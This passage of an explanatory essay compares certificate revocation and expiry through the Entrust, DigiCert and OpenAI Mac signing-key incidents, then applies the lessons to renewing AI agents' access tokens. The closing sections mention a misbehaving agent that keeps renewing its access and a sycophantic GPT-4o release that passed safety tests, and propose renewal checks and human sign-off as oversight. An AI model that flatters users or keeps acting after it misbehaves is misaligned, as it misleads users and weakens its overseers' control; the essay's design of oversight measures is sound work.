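One bank had banned all changes to its systems until April and wanted at least three months. Another customer had promised its own clients 90 days' notice of new certificates. Entrust didn't remind customers that their contracts allowed immediate revocation, and thought it could be irresponsible to use that power without considering the circumstances. It said customers treat security emergencies differently from other errors, so these delays may overstate how long customers would take after a theft.

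In May, Mozilla wrote in an open letter to its community that the incidents had been relatively minor at first, but Entrust's response had made them much worse. On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Although late revocation was one reason for the decision, Google let existing certificates run until they expired, to limit disruption to their owners.

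The CA/Browser Forum has since required every authority to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it each year. Mozilla also considered making authorities revoke a random sample of certificates as a drill. In the discussion *MRSP 3.0*, one authority objected that its contracts didn't provide for revoking a working certificate just to test a procedure.

### OpenAI's Mac apps

None of these authorities was dealing with a stolen key. In 2026, OpenAI twice had reason to fear that a signing key had been stolen, and each time it waited about a month before fully revoking the certificate it used to sign its Mac apps.

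On 31 March, an automated job that OpenAI used in signing its apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. With that signing material, an attacker could have made a fake app that appeared to come from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), which OpenAI published on 10 April, concludes that the attacker probably didn't get it, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI decided to treat the certificate as stolen anyway, but scheduled full revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure.

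OpenAI could delay revocation with less risk because macOS checks for more than a valid signature. By default, a downloaded app also needs Apple's approval, called notarisation, which developers request for each app. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarisations under the old certificate. A thief could still sign a fake ChatGPT app but couldn't get it notarised, so macOS would block it unless the user deliberately overrode the protection. OpenAI also reviewed the apps already notarised with the exposed material and found none that it didn't recognise.

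The block on notarisation affected only new apps, whereas full revocation would make macOS block new downloads and first launches of any app signed with the old certificate, including genuine ones. Delaying revocation gave people time to install new versions through the apps' built-in updates. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

The TanStack attack, in which malicious packages carried valid attestations, came on 11 May, three days after that deadline. It affected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attacker took some credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Mac, Windows and iOS apps. OpenAI scheduled full revocation of the Mac certificate for 12 June, 32 days after the attack, and gave almost the same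 explanation as before.

The app versions listed in the two notices suggest that the Mac certificate exposed in May was the one OpenAI had introduced after the Axios incident. Mac users therefore faced two update deadlines five weeks apart. OpenAI had been adding protections against malicious packages since the first incident, but the two employees' computers didn't have them yet.

The best argument for waiting is that the block on notarisation removed most of the danger without stopping any genuine app. Immediate revocation could have left people searching the web for a working installer, just when OpenAI was warning them about fake ones. But the block doesn't protect users whom an attacker persuades to override the macOS security warning. Misuse can also go unnoticed despite monitoring, and a thief can learn from the published revocation date how long the certificate will keep working.

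OpenAI allowed 28 days before revocation after its April announcement and 30 days after its May one. The delay is easier to defend in April, when theft seemed unlikely, than in May, when an attacker had certainly taken credentials from the repositories. OpenAI seems to have based both delays on how long users need to update rather than on the likelihood of theft. It had found no malware signed with its certificates when it published either notice, but each notice came at the start of the waiting period, so these findings don't rule out later misuse.

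Much of the difficulty arose because one certificate covered many releases. If OpenAI could have signed each release with a separate ten-minute certificate, the repositories would have held no lasting key to steal, and nobody would have had to block genuine apps in order to block a thief. In the Axios incident, though, malicious code inside the signing job might still have signed something while the job was running.

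### When ending is the default

To revoke a certificate, an authority has to act against a customer who may be pleading for more time. A certificate with an expiry date stops being valid unless somebody issues a new one, so the customer has to justify renewal. In principle this should lead to better decisions, because the safe outcome follows if the authority does nothing.

Entrust, for example, stopped issuing faulty certificates on 18 March. If they had lasted 47 days, the last would have expired on 4 May, about five weeks before Entrust finished revoking them. If they had lasted 160 hours, the last would have expired on 25 March. The banks couldn't have asked for an extension, because a certificate's expiry date is fixed.

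Expiry would also have changed what Alegeus had to ask of the court. A restraining order can forbid DigiCert from revoking a certificate, but the certificate would still expire. Alegeus would have had to ask the court to make DigiCert issue a new one, which is a more demanding request, and Alegeus could have bought one from another authority.

Regular expiry also gives owners practice at replacing certificates. A bank that replaces its certificates every month can't rely on a process that takes three months, so it will be better prepared when an authority has to revoke one. Each renewal serves the same purpose as the drill Mozilla considered, but doesn't require revoking a working certificate.

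However, expiry can be slower than even a late revocation. DigiCert revoked its customers' certificates four days after its deadline, but that was still about six weeks before a new 47-day certificate would have expired.

An approaching expiry date can also become a reason not to revoke. Let's Encrypt defended its decision partly by pointing out that its certificates lasted only 90 days. In an earlier incident, Entrust at first planned to let faulty certificates expire, and only later agreed to revoke them. Waiting for expiry may be sensible when little time remains and the fault is harmless, but an authority can make the same argument about a dangerous fault.

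Requiring a good reason to keep a credential works only if someone has time to judge the reasons. After the court order, DigiCert (2024) asked customers who needed more time to explain their exceptional circumstances by 31 July, and said it would treat silence as consent to revocation. So many customers sent explanations that staff couldn't assess them, and on 1 August DigiCert postponed revocation for everyone who hadn't confirmed a replacement.

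### Automatic renewal

With automatic renewal, a website again keeps a valid certificate by default. Its software requests a new one on schedule, and the authority issues it if the domain check succeeds. HARICA objected to the 47-day limit partly for this reason, arguing that an authority with faulty checks doesn't solve the problem by repeating them more often.

Renewal corrects a mistake only if the authority looks again at whatever was wrong. In 2024, an authority could rely on an earlier check for up to 398 days, so DigiCert's customers could have renewed short-lived certificates several times on the basis of one faulty check.

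The issuer can also renew a certificate when it knows it shouldn't. Entrust issued faulty certificates for two weeks after it had confirmed the mistake. Shorter lifetimes would have made no difference during those two weeks, because Entrust could have replaced each expiring certificate with an equally faulty one.

AI agents' access tokens also renew automatically, and a misbehaving agent still passes the issuer's identity check. Expiry therefore doesn't prompt anyone to decide to stop the agent, though it can help carry out that decision.

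### What a renewal check could examine

None of these incident reports proposes a renewal check for AI systems, so the following is an inference from them. Before renewing an agent's access, the issuer could examine:

- whether the agent's task is still open, and whether a named person is still responsible for it
- whether the model, instructions and tools are the ones that person approved
- whether services have refused an unusual number of the agent's calls since the last renewal, or its spending has jumped
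- whether anyone has reported harm that nobody has yet investigated

For a hosted model, the check could require that the current version has passed its safety tests and that those tests cover the faults users have reported since release. Without the second requirement, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have passed, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

Software could answer most of these questions from existing records, but people can't review every token. A company with 100 agents using one-hour tokens would renew them about 900,000 times a year. At one minute each, the reviews would take 15,000 hours, which is full-time work for about eight people, and they would probably soon start approving requests without reading them. Reviewing each agent once a week for ten minutes would take about 870 hours a year, or roughly half of one person's working time.

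The company could therefore combine the two. Software would run the simple checks before issuing each token, and a person would renew a separate weekly permission that the agent needs to get tokens. If that person did nothing, the agent would lose access within a week, or up to an hour later if its last token was still valid. A serious fault would still call for immediate revocation.

The automated check would need to be very accurate. If it wrongly refused one renewal in a thousand, the company would have 900 interruptions a year, or nine per agent. Its staff would soon want to loosen or bypass it, just as DigiCert's customers wanted exceptions.

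It also matters who approves exceptions. Entrust was deciding whether to inconvenience its own paying customers, and a company that renews permission for its own model would have a similar conflict of interest. The company could give the decision to someone outside the product team and publish the reason for each extension. Mozilla already expects authorities to explain delayed revocations publicly, customer by customer, and those explanations helped outsiders challenge Entrust. Even so, Google acted only after what it described as a six-year pattern of problems.
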